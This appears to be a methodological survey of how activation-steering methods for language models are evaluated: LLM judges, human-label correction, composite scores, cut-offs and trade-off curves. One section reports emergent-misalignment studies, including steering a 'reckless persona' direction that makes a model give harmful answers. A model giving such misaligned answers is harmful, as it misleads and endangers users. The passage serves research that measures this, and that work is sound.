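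If the distance is 3.0 for the judge and 1.5 for people, the ratio is 2. A text then has to be more extreme to get the highest or lowest grade from the judge than from people. For seven LLM judges, the ratio was almost always above 1. It ranged from 1.33 to 2.29 for the fluency of news summaries and from 0.98 to 1.66 for coherence. GPT-4o mini, which is also AxBench's judge, had the highest ratio for fluency. Part of the excess may come from noise in the human ratings, since statistical models of this kind pull uncertain estimates towards the middle and so shrink the human distance.

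On text tasks, the judges' quality estimates rose with the human grades. The researchers conclude from this that judges and people measure the same thing on differently stretched scales, and that rescaling may reduce the difference. But rescaling can't change the order of the texts, and the judges' scores for single texts correlated with human scores at only 0.2 to 0.5. On image tasks the correlations were near zero, which suggests that the judges were measuring something else.

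Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 small open models with eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) on 1,600 news summaries. They used the many-facet Rasch model, which adjusts for strict raters and for attributes on which high scores are rare. Even with these adjustments, the human and LLM estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37.

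The result depended heavily on which people set the standard:

| LLM judges | Human raters | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | Experts and crowd workers | 0.37 |
| The seven with at least 7 billion parameters | Experts and crowd workers | 0.41 |
| The seven with at least 7 billion parameters | Experts only | 0.69 |

Removing the smallest judges barely changed the correlation, but removing the crowd workers raised it considerably. A paper that reports only "agreement with humans" leaves out important information about who those humans were.

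Cong and colleagues also examined which ratings stayed far from the model's predictions after all the adjustments. These hard cases were mostly different for people and LLMs, with a correlation of 0.15. A summary's consistency with its source was hard more often for LLMs than for people (75 per cent of cases against 51), while coherence was hard more often for people (57 against 35). Fluency was equally hard for both. Noise must account for some of the mismatch, since each case had at most eight human ratings. Still, it is risky to have people rate only the texts on which LLM judges disagree, because the judges may agree on a wrong rating for other texts.

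### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A judge that is wrong about many single outputs can still help to estimate an average, if people label a random sample and the researcher uses their labels to correct it. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it for yes-or-no labels:

corrected share = judge's share − average of (judge's label − human label)

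Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a method's steered recipes is fluent. The judge accepts 620 of 1,000 recipes. People and the judge both label another 100, drawn at random from the same method's output, with these invented results:

| | Judge: fluent | Judge: not fluent |
|---|---|---|
| People: fluent | 58 | 12 |
| People: not fluent | 2 | 28 |

The judge accepts 60 of these recipes and people accept 70, so the judge's average error is −0.10. Subtracting this error from 0.62 gives a corrected share of 0.72.

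The uncertainty has two sources, the judge's labels on the 1,000 recipes and its errors on the 100:

variance = 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + (0.14 − 0.10²) / 100 = 0.00024 + 0.00130 = 0.00154

The 0.14 is the share of recipes on which the judge and people disagree. The square root of the variance is 0.039, and 1.96 times that gives the 95 per cent interval:

| Estimate | Share fluent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
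| Judge alone | 62% | 59–65% |
| People alone | 70% | 61–79% |
| Judge corrected by people | 72% | 64–80% |

The judge's own interval is narrow and probably centered on the wrong value. The corrected interval is more than twice as wide, but still slightly narrower than the interval from the human labels alone.

A refined version of the method gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

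effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of human labels, N the total number of outputs and ρ the correlation between the judge and people. In the recipe example, ρ² is 0.51, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores give the same precision as about 186 human labels alone, and the interval narrows to ±6.6 points.

The gain would be smaller with some of the judges used for steering. If AxBench's judge correlates with people at 0.58, human labels for 100 of the 2,500 final answers for one method and task would be worth about 148 labels. For fluency, where Xenos and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19, the same 100 labels would be worth only about 104. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

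To compare two methods, researchers need human labels for both, because the judge may misrate them by different amounts. Equal errors cancel out, but if the judge underrates one method by ten points and the other by two, the measured difference is off by eight points, and rating more outputs only makes that wrong difference look more certain. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each method, on the same randomly chosen prompts, and using separate data to improve the judge's prompt.

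LLM judges that agree closely with people still need correction. In Arawjo's simulations with graded ratings, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90 on standard measures. A likely reason is that these judges' ratings have little random noise, so even a small bias towards one method becomes statistically significant.

The correction requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample, because labelling only the clearest or strangest ones would give the wrong average error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a different correction that can still be valid when the labelled and unlabelled outputs differ in quality, if an assumption about the judge holds. Both corrections move the average towards the opinion of whoever supplied the labels, and expert cooks and crowd workers could have different opinions.

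## Combining the attributes into one score

Even a well-corrected judge gives each output three separate scores, for the concept, the instruction and fluency. A researcher has to pick one steering strength or decide which of two methods is better, and the answer often depends on which score is used. A composite score uses a formula to combine the three into one number.

A judge who picks the better answer overall also weighs the attributes, but nobody else can see how or catch a mistake in the weighing. With a published formula, anyone can check the result. For example, *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, combines three scores with a harmonic mean and reports that a model with 90, 90 and 30 gets 50.6, but readers can recalculate the score and find that it should be 54.0.

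A formula also makes tuning repeatable. AxBench uses its composite score to choose each concept's steering strength on half of the instructions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) does this more thoroughly. It divides 16 sentence openings into five groups, chooses the strength on four groups and scores it on the fifth, then repeats the process until each group has been used for scoring. But *Beyond Steering Vector* notes that picking the best strength for every concept can hide how sensitive a method is to that choice.

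### Six formulas and three recipes

Let C, I and F be the grades for concept, instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2. Suppose a judge gives the unsteered bread recipe (0, 2, 2), since it is a good recipe without any sea, and the medium-strength recipe (2, 1, 1). For high strength, take the unreadable fragments "Bread sea flour sea knead" and suppose they get (2, 2, 0). The usual formulas then give:

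| Rule | Formula | Unsteered | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (C + I + F) / 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Weighted mean, concept counting double | (2C + I + F) / 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Geometric mean | (C × I × F)^(1/3) | 0 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any grade is 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Minimum | Lowest of C, I and F | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold rule | C if F is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

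The arithmetic mean gives all three outputs the same score, because two points gained on the concept make up for two points lost on fluency. Giving the concept more weight raises the medium recipe above the unsteered one, but can't raise it above the fragments while instruction and fluency have equal weights. The other four rules all rank the medium recipe first, because under them a strong attribute can't make up for a missing one.

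Equal weights aren't neutral either. Instruction and fluency make up two thirds of the arithmetic mean, and both reward the model for writing as it would have without steering. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, found a similar imbalance in its plain average of nine metrics, where six metrics scored by an LLM judge make up 67 per cent of the total. The other three are calculated. Weighting the two groups equally raises Claude Opus 4.6's score from about 0.79 to 0.83, though it barely changes the ranking of the models.

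Wu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for AxBench because it heavily penalises a poor score on any one attribute. Since the grades are 0, 1 and 2, the composite works much like a threshold rule with a small bonus for quality. Of the 27 possible combinations of grades, 19 contain a zero and therefore score 0, and the other eight produce only four values (1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2). Raising an output's only zero to a 1 adds between 1 and 1.5 points, while raising a 1 to a 2 adds at most 0.5.

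The combined score also can't show why a method fails. A method that never adds the concept and one that always ruins the prose both score 0. *Beyond Steering Vector* warns that scores varying little from answer to answer can look reliable when most of them are near zero, as happened with two weak variants of its method. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) plots the three separate scores beside the harmonic mean, along with their spread across training runs, which makes both problems visible.

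Chang and Yasin (2025), in *Fusion Steering*, used an equally weighted average to measure factual accuracy. They steered a small Gemma model on 260 questions that it had previously answered wrongly, and scored each answer as

score = 0.5 × word overlap with the correct answer + 0.5 × (LLM grade / 5)

Chang and Yasin counted an answer as accurate if it scored at least 0.6. With their best method, 25.4 per cent of answers were accurate, against 3.5 per cent without steering. But the LLM grade runs from 1 to 5, so an answer with perfect overlap and a grade of 1 scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and passes. This could matter because steering increased the number of answers with a grade of 1, and Chang and Yasin describe answers whose syntax broke down as the model imitated the reference text. When a stricter judge accepted only fully correct answers, the best method scored 13.1 per cent and the unsteered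 model scored 0.

Chang and Yasin chose the steering settings with a different formula, 0.7 times overlap minus 0.3 times normalised perplexity, where lower perplexity stands for better fluency. They tried five settings for each question and kept the one that scored highest against the correct answer. Overlap then made up half of the final score, so some of the gain may come from using the correct answers to pick the best of five attempts. AxBench avoids this by splitting its instructions.

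### Averaging before or after combining

Suppose a steering method turns half of its outputs into fragments that score (2, 2, 0) and leaves the rest unchanged at (0, 2, 2). None of the outputs is useful, and the average of their harmonic means is 0. But if the researcher first averages each attribute over all the outputs, the result is (1, 2, 1), whose harmonic mean is 1.2. The medium-strength recipe gets the same score, although this method produced no output like it.

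Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, showed that this can fool a real evaluation. The task was to rewrite sentences in another style, such as formal English, while keeping their meaning. They built a deliberately useless system that copied its input some of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. The copies kept the meaning and the random sentences had the right style, so both averages looked respectable:

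| System | Geometric mean of the averages | Average of the per-sentence products |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Earlier system from 2019 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Earlier system from 2020 | 58.5 | 18.6 |

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 style-transfer papers. Only five combined their metrics, and only three reported absolute performance after combining them sentence by sentence.

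The error is always in the same direction. Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that, for two quantities, the harmonic mean of the averages is never lower than the average of the harmonic means, and that the gap can reach half the length of the scale. With three attributes the gap can be larger. In the example above it is 1.2, which is 60 per cent of the scale. The two calculations can also rank systems differently. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, making a classifier more biased raised the harmonic mean of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the average of the harmonic means from 0.49 to 0.48.

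If a steering paper reports only the average concept, instruction and fluency scores, readers therefore can't calculate the composite, and will overestimate it if they put those averages into the formula. For readers to calculate it, the paper has to publish the grades of the individual outputs, or at least how often each combination of grades occurred.

### When new labels change the winner

Combining the grades of each output first still leaves a problem with the grades themselves. Suppose method M succeeds completely half the time, with (2, 2, 2), and otherwise leaves out the concept, with (0, 2, 2). Method N always produces a faint touch of the concept in a fluent answer that drifts a little from the request, which scores (1, 1, 2). Now call the grades 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, without changing what any of them means:

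| Labels | M | N | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | (2 + 0) / 2 = 1.00 | 1.20 | N |
| 1, 2, 3 | (3 + 1.8) / 2 = 2.40 | 2.25 | M |

The two methods tie if the labels start at exactly one third. The descriptions "not present", "minimally present" and "fully present" don't determine where the labels should start.

The harmonic and geometric means depend on ratios, so they need a scale with a true zero. With labels from 0 to 2, a minimal presence is infinitely better than none, while with labels from 1 to 3 it is only twice as good. Moving the starting point doesn't change the ranking by arithmetic mean, which puts M ahead with either set of labels, but the arithmetic mean does need equal steps between grades. Judges' grades aren't guaranteed to have a true zero or equal steps.

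Researchers probably borrowed the harmonic mean from the F-measure, which combines a classifier's precision (the share of its hits that are right) with its recall (the share of the right items it finds). Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls even that use "based on a mistake", but he grants that the harmonic mean often suits rates. For example, a car that drives out at 30 kilometres an hour and back at 60 averages 40, the harmonic mean, because it spends twice as long on the slow leg. Fluency grades aren't rates, whereas precision and recall are at least proportions with a real zero.

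Counting the outputs that reach a chosen grade on all three attributes avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on how the grades are numbered. Half of M's outputs and all of N's get at least the middle grade on all three, while half of M's and none of N's get the top grade on all three. The winner still depends on the cut-off, but unlike the numbering of the grades, the cut-off is a decision about what counts as good enough, which a researcher can defend.

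Results from some benchmarks suggest that the choice of mean has little effect on rankings. *ATLAS* ranked 26 models with harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means, and the geometric and arithmetic rankings each had a rank correlation of at least 0.995 with the harmonic one. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting models on moral questions, found that changing the mean moved no strategy by more than one place, although the arithmetic mean raised one unbalanced strategy's score from 0.224 to 0.392.

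The formulas probably agree less on steered outputs than on general-purpose models, because steered outputs rarely score well on every attribute at once. A strong general-purpose model tends to score well on all of them, so any average puts it near the top.

Once the outputs have been graded, recomputing a ranking with two or three formulas requires no new grading, and a lead that holds under all of them doesn't depend on which formula is right.

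### Cut-offs and shrinking denominators

The best-known threshold rule comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who studied emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. An LLM judge rates each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

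Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied the rule to steering. He added a "reckless persona" direction to the activations of an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and collected 700 answers at each strength:

| Strength | Coherent answers | Misaligned by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 45.4% |
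| 0.50 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% |

(At 0.50 the second figure exceeds the first, presumably because Nadaf averages the misalignment rate over groups of prompts.)

The coherence condition is necessary. A random vector at strength 0.75 left no coherent answers, and the judge's average alignment score fell to 21, so without the condition incoherent answers would have looked badly misaligned. But the condition also makes the rate of coherent, misaligned answers fall from 45.4 to 5.4 per cent between strengths 0.30 and 0.50. The model therefore appears better aligned at 0.50, even though 87.4 per cent of the few answers that were still coherent were misaligned.

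Papers differ in which of these figures they report. Nadaf divides by all answers, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) divides by only the coherent ones, which would turn the fall in Nadaf's data into a steep rise. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. The first gives the rate at which a user will see coherent misaligned answers, and the second gives the rate of misalignment among coherent answers. The second rate becomes less reliable as the text breaks down, because fewer coherent answers remain. If only 4.7 per cent of 700 answers are coherent, the rate is based on about 33.

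The exact cut-off can matter too. When Nadaf's judge rated a fine-tuned model, more than four fifths of the alignment scores were either 20 or 30, so counting a 30 as misaligned would have changed the rate greatly. Domingues and colleagues require coherence above 50 rather than at least 50, which could matter if the judge often gives round numbers. They also check whether the order of their models stays the same across 15 combinations of cut-offs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) moved the alignment cut-off from 20 to 40, and the direction of change stayed the same in over 96 per cent of its 75 runs. The direction of a change therefore seems much safer to report than the rate.

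### Quality among the successes

Another way to avoid mixing attributes is to average quality only over the outputs that show the target. This measures how good the text is when steering works, but it compares different sets of prompts.

Suppose 100 people ask for recipes, and the unsteered model mentions the sea in ten of them, all for fish soup, with an average fluency of 1.9. Steering adds the sea to another 50 recipes, all for difficult pastries, on which the model averages 1.5 with or without steering. The average fluency of the recipes that mention the sea falls from 1.9 to (10 × 1.9 + 50 × 1.5) / 60 = 1.57, although steering didn't damage any recipe. The bias can also raise this conditional average. If strong steering ruins most texts so badly that they no longer mention the sea, the average includes only the remaining texts and may be high.

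Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*. They steered models towards metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm, sometimes with a vector taken from another language. For Qwen3-8B, the quality of the figurative outputs averaged 2.50 out of 4 without steering, 2.80 with a vector from the same language and 2.67 with one from another language. The confidence intervals for both improvements include zero, and Liu and colleagues warn that the prompts can differ between conditions.

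Over all outputs, steering with vectors from other languages did visible damage:

| Share of Qwen3-8B's outputs | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the intended figure of speech | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Shows it and has coherence of at least 2 out of 4 | 8.5% | 17.9% |
| Has coherence below 2 | 1.5% | 20.9% |

By subtraction, about a tenth of the steered outputs with the figure of speech were incoherent, compared with nearly a quarter of those without it. Most of the incoherent outputs were therefore ones that a conditional score leaves out. The joint success rate in the middle row avoids this selection by keeping every output in the denominator, but it counts a coherent literal sentence and an incoherent one as equal failures.

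A fairer conditional comparison would use only the prompts on which both the steered and the unsteered model show the target. That would remove the difference between fish soup and pastry, but it would cover only the prompts where steering was least needed.

### Weights that someone can justify

All the formulas so far embody a view of how much fluency a little more of the sea is worth, and their users rarely argue for it. Decision theory offers a way to ask. Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), build a utility function from a person's choices between gambles. For two attributes, sea content s and recipe quality q, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a common form is

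U = k₁s + k₂q + (1 − k₁ − k₂)sq

To find k₁, the researcher asks a person whether they would prefer a recipe with full sea content and no quality, or a gamble that yields a perfect recipe with probability p and a worthless one otherwise. k₁ is the value of p at which the person has no preference. Repeating the question with a recipe that has full quality and no sea content gives k₂.

A cook might answer 0.1 and 0.3. The fragments then score 0.1, the unsteered recipe scores 0.3, and a medium recipe with s = 0.6 and q = 0.7 scores 0.06 + 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.52. Unlike the harmonic mean, this function gives the unsteered recipe a higher score than the fragments.

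The formula assumes that the cook's attitude to gambles on one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. A weighted average, which omits the last term, also assumes that the cook doesn't mind whether a method produces half fragments and half unsteered recipes, or half perfect recipes and half worthless ones, because each attribute is present half the time in both. With the cook's answers, the formula gives the first method 0.2 and the second 0.5. A weighted average is unsuitable for anyone who prefers the second method.

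Asking people directly how important each attribute is takes less effort. In the analytic hierarchy process, people judge how many times as important one criterion is as another, and *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes a study in which an LLM made these judgments. But whether fluency matters more than the sea theme depends on how much of each is lost. Losing the whole theme is worse than a typo, though losing one mention of a wave is not as bad as gibberish.

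Engineers often use desirability functions, which Derringer and Suich described in 1980 for problems such as designing a rubber compound for tyres. The researcher sets a lowest acceptable value L and a target T for each attribute, and converts each score y into a desirability:

d = ((y − L) / (T − L))^r, with 0 below L and 1 above T

The overall score is the geometric mean of the desirabilities. The exponent r sets how quickly desirability increases as a score rises from L to T. With L = 40, T = 80 and r = 1, a fluency score of 60 has a desirability of 0.5.

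This combines a cut-off with a sliding scale, and it stops rewarding fluency once the text is good enough. It assumes that the researcher can name meaningful limits, and that a score below the lower limit on one attribute makes the others worthless. The geometric mean also makes the overall score rise more steeply just above the lower limit than the sliding scale suggests. If the concept and instruction scores are perfect, raising fluency from 40 to 45 lifts the overall score from 0 to 0.5, and the next 35 points add only the other half. The choice of L therefore needs as much scrutiny as a threshold would.

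The third approach is to learn the weights from people's overall preferences. People choose the better of two steered outputs, and a regression finds the weights that best predict their choices from the differences in grades:

ln [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = w_C(C_i − C_j) + w_I(I_i − I_j) + w_F(F_i − F_j)

The researcher could then use a few hundred choices to set the formula's weights, apply it to thousands of outputs that nobody has compared, and test it on choices held back from the fitting. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* describes HD-Eval, a system that trains its aggregation on human preferences, though it is designed for evaluating text in general.

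This linear version assumes that a point of fluency is always worth the same amount of sea content. People may stop caring about the sea once the prose becomes unreadable, so the formula probably also needs a product term or a cut-off. It also assumes that the three grades cover everything people care about. If readers reject steered recipes because the quantities are wrong, the regression will attribute their dislike to whichever grade falls at the same time.

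Noise in the judge's grades distorts the weights too. If half the variation in the fluency grades is random error, the regression will roughly halve fluency's weight, even if readers care about it just as much. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* adds that LLM scores are often skewed and squeezed into the middle of the scale, which makes regression weights less trustworthy. If the judge's fluency grades match people's as poorly as they did in the human study by Xenos and colleagues, the fitted weights could make it look as if readers hardly mind broken prose. Using people's own grades to fit the weights would reduce the problem, but the formula would still have to run on the judge's grades.

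## Comparing methods by their trade-off curves

Weights that fit one group of readers won't suit everyone. For example, a seaside hotel that wants the sea in every recipe and a cook who just wants a usable recipe can agree on all the grades and still prefer different methods. A composite score applies the same weights to both, and it can hide what each would have to give up.

Yang and colleagues tested two prompts on Gemma-2-9B that show the problem. Another model wrote the first prompt specially for each concept. The second was a fixed instruction to include the concept even if the answer doesn't make sense. These are the changes from the unsteered model over 50 concepts, on 0–2 scales:

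| Prompt | Composite gain | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially written | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |

AxBench's composite score, a harmonic mean, is nearly the same for both prompts, even though the fixed instruction adds a third more of the concept and strays much further from the request. The hotel might well want the second prompt, though the cook would surely prefer the first.

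Some choices need no weights at all. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, asked two Llama models to answer 171 exam questions in 14 styles, such as humorous or concise. They compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool that turns a description of a style into changes to the model's activations:

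| Model | Method | Style (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both together | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both together | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

On the smaller model, the combination dominates Auto Steer alone, so it is the better choice there for anyone who cares only about these three measures. On the larger model, no method dominates another. The comparison includes only one setting per method, so it can't distinguish a bad method from a good one applied too strongly.

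### From a sweep to a curve

To draw a trade-off curve, a researcher runs a method at a range of strengths on the same prompts and averages the target and side-effect scores separately at each strength. Each strength gives one point, and a line joins the points in order of strength. Strength is on neither axis, so methods can be compared even if their strengths are in different units.

Castillo and colleagues did this with 12 strengths, 100 concepts and ten instructions per concept. They treat the concept score as the effect of steering and the other two scores as its cost, which they combine into one quality score, the harmonic mean of instruction-following and fluency. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-3B, with difference-of-means vectors and with a linear probe, a direction taken from a classifier that detects the concept:

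| Strength | Difference of means: concept | Quality | Linear probe: concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.73 | 0.28 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.30 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.46 |

At strength 1, difference of means scores higher on the concept and the probe scores higher on quality, so that row doesn't show which method is better. Comparing them at similar concept scores is more useful. The probe needs strength 6 to reach a concept score of 0.37, and its quality is then 1.46. Difference of means has a quality of 1.73 at a concept score of 0.35. It also does better when the methods are matched on quality. At a quality of about 1.46, its concept score is 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the probe.

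Apart from tiny differences at the weakest settings, the difference-of-means curve is above the probe's wherever the probe has been tested, so difference-of-means dominates the probe over that range. The probe was still gaining at strength 6, so we don't know how it would perform at higher strengths.

Difference of means gets worse on both axes after strength 2, so there is no reason to use higher strengths. Yang and colleagues end each of their curves at its highest concept score, which leaves out such points.

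### The greatest strength that keeps quality intact

Matching methods on text quality suits anyone who has a minimum standard for the text and wants as much of the target trait as that standard allows. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* compares methods for steering extraversion this way, using the widest range from introverted to extraverted that each method can cover without losing text quality. Adding vectors to a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompts on two of the three personality tests.

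For emotions, the same study sets aside methods whose fluency averages below 4 out of 5. Its results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much this rule matters:

| Method | Texts with the target emotion | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Vectors in all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| Vectors in all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 |
| Vectors in two middle layers, strength 5 | 74.6% | 4.3 |

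Vectors score higher than the prompt when fluency is ignored, but the prompt leads by nearly 13 points when the cut-off is applied. Part of that lead could come from testing widely spaced strengths, since the fluency of all-layer steering drops from 4.5 at one setting to 2.4 at the next. Linear interpolation between those settings puts all-layer steering at about 77 per cent when fluency is 4, still well below the prompt.

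A minimum standard is also a kind of weighting, since it gives the prompt no credit for a fluency of 4.6 instead of 4.

### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues published the broadest set of trade-off curves in October 2026. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen steer activations, two are the prompts described above, and two are forms of fine-tuning.

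The suite has 15 metrics. One is the concept score, and eleven measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the request
- knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and obedience to checkable instructions
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The other three metrics measure how well a method's gains carry over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

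To plot side effects on one axis, Yang and colleagues convert each of the eleven into a loss d, the drop from the unsteered score as a share of the scale's length, and average them with equal weights:

composite side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

On both models, no activation-steering method beat the specially written prompt on concept expression without a larger composite side effect. The best of these methods was A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12. On the 2B model, the figures were 1.20 and 0.11.

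A-PSR nevertheless beats the same prompt on AxBench's composite score, with a gain of 1.18 compared with 1.03 on the 50 concepts used in the first table. The results are compatible because AxBench's score includes only two of the eleven side effects.

A-PSR expresses more of the concept than prompting does, so neither method dominates the other, and the finding doesn't show that prompting is better. Dominating the prompt is also a demanding test. A method that expressed slightly less of the concept than the prompt but had no side effects would fail it, though many people would choose that method.

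The average of eleven measures can hide differences among them, just as AxBench's score does. A composite of 0.12 could mean that every measure fell by 12 per cent of its scale, or that one fell by its full scale, another fell by a third and nine didn't change. Reducing every answer to gibberish would add only 0.09 to the composite through the fluency measure. Gibberish would affect some of the other measures too, but five of the eleven use the probabilities that the model assigns to ready-made answers, not text that it writes.

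Gains on one measure can also offset losses on another. Weak steering sometimes improved scores, including on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, some of these gains vanished or became losses, so those gains apparently came from the steered concept rather than from a slight disturbance of the model.

To check whether the equal weights had produced the main result, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for each of three patterns. They then counted how often the prompt stayed undominated by any other method at any strength:

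| Pattern of weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

Equal weighting doesn't explain the result. The last row shows that, for people who care about only one or two side effects, another method beats the prompt on both axes in roughly one case in nine on the smaller model and one in thirteen on the larger. Changing the weights also can't make up for a missing measure, such as whether the steered recipe is correct.

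Trained methods generally had better curves than those that compute a direction from activations alone, but they can need more data. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR's composite gain on the 9B model was 0.91, below the prompt's 1.06 in the same test.

Curves measured on English requests can also understate how much steering harms outputs in other languages. When Yang and colleagues switched from English requests to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the concept gain from difference of means on the 2B model stayed at 0.31, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance fell more in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods they compared on that model.

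### Choosing the operating point

A trade-off curve covers every steering strength, but a leaderboard or product requires a single strength, called the operating point. Choosing the best strength on the same prompts used for the final score inflates that score, because the chosen strength's lead on those prompts is partly due to chance.

Suppose 14 strengths all have a true score of 1.0, and the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. An average of ten answers is then typically off by about 0.25, and the highest of 14 such averages is typically about 1.43 instead of 1.0. Prompting has no strength to tune, so its score isn't inflated this way.

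AxBench's split of its instructions prevents this, because a strength that scores well by luck on one half gains no advantage on the other. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full set of prompts, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because they chose one strength per method for all 500 concepts. Each average covers 5,000 answers, and the same calculation gives an excess of 0.02, far less than A-PSR's lead over the prompt on AxBench's composite.

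The main finding doesn't depend on these choices, since it is based on every strength. Luck would, if anything, work against it, because more than 200 settings of other methods had a chance to dominate one prompt.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used separate validation data to choose the steering layer and strength. They also discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without that filter, steering became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but its side effects often more than doubled.

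### Keeping side effects apart

Siu and colleagues steered three small models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. Their main measure of side effects, entanglement, is the typical size of the change on everything except the target:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Entanglement squares each change in score, so gains and losses both increase it. If one score rises by 0.10 and another falls by 0.10, entanglement is 0.10, while SteerScope's composite is 0. The composite is the better measure of overall damage, and entanglement is better for someone who wants the model to stay as it was. For instance, steering against hallucination moved one model's political views to the left and another's to the right, which is hard to score as damage or improvement. Social behaviours such as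 flattery were among the most affected, whereas reasoning changed by less than 2 per cent.

Siu and colleagues also combine effectiveness and entanglement into a single number by dividing the first by the second. This ratio can be high even when steering has little effect. For example, a method that closes 8 per cent of the gap to a perfect score with an entanglement of 0.01 gets a ratio of 8, while one that closes 60 per cent with an entanglement of 0.10 gets 6. In their results, one method had a ratio above 7 for bias on two of the three models, although no successful bias steering closed even a fifth of the gap.

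In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) use geometry to distinguish changing a text too little from changing it in the wrong way. They study prompts that ask a model to rewrite a text, for example to make it harder to read without changing its formality. The original text, the goal and the model's output are points in a "goal-space" with one axis, from 0 to 1, for each attribute. The gap between the output and the goal has two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality is the movement perpendicular to that direction, divided by the total distance moved.

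Suppose a recipe starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7. The rewritten recipe scores 0.6 for both:

- miscalibration = (0.7 − 0.6) / (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.33
- orthogonality = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71

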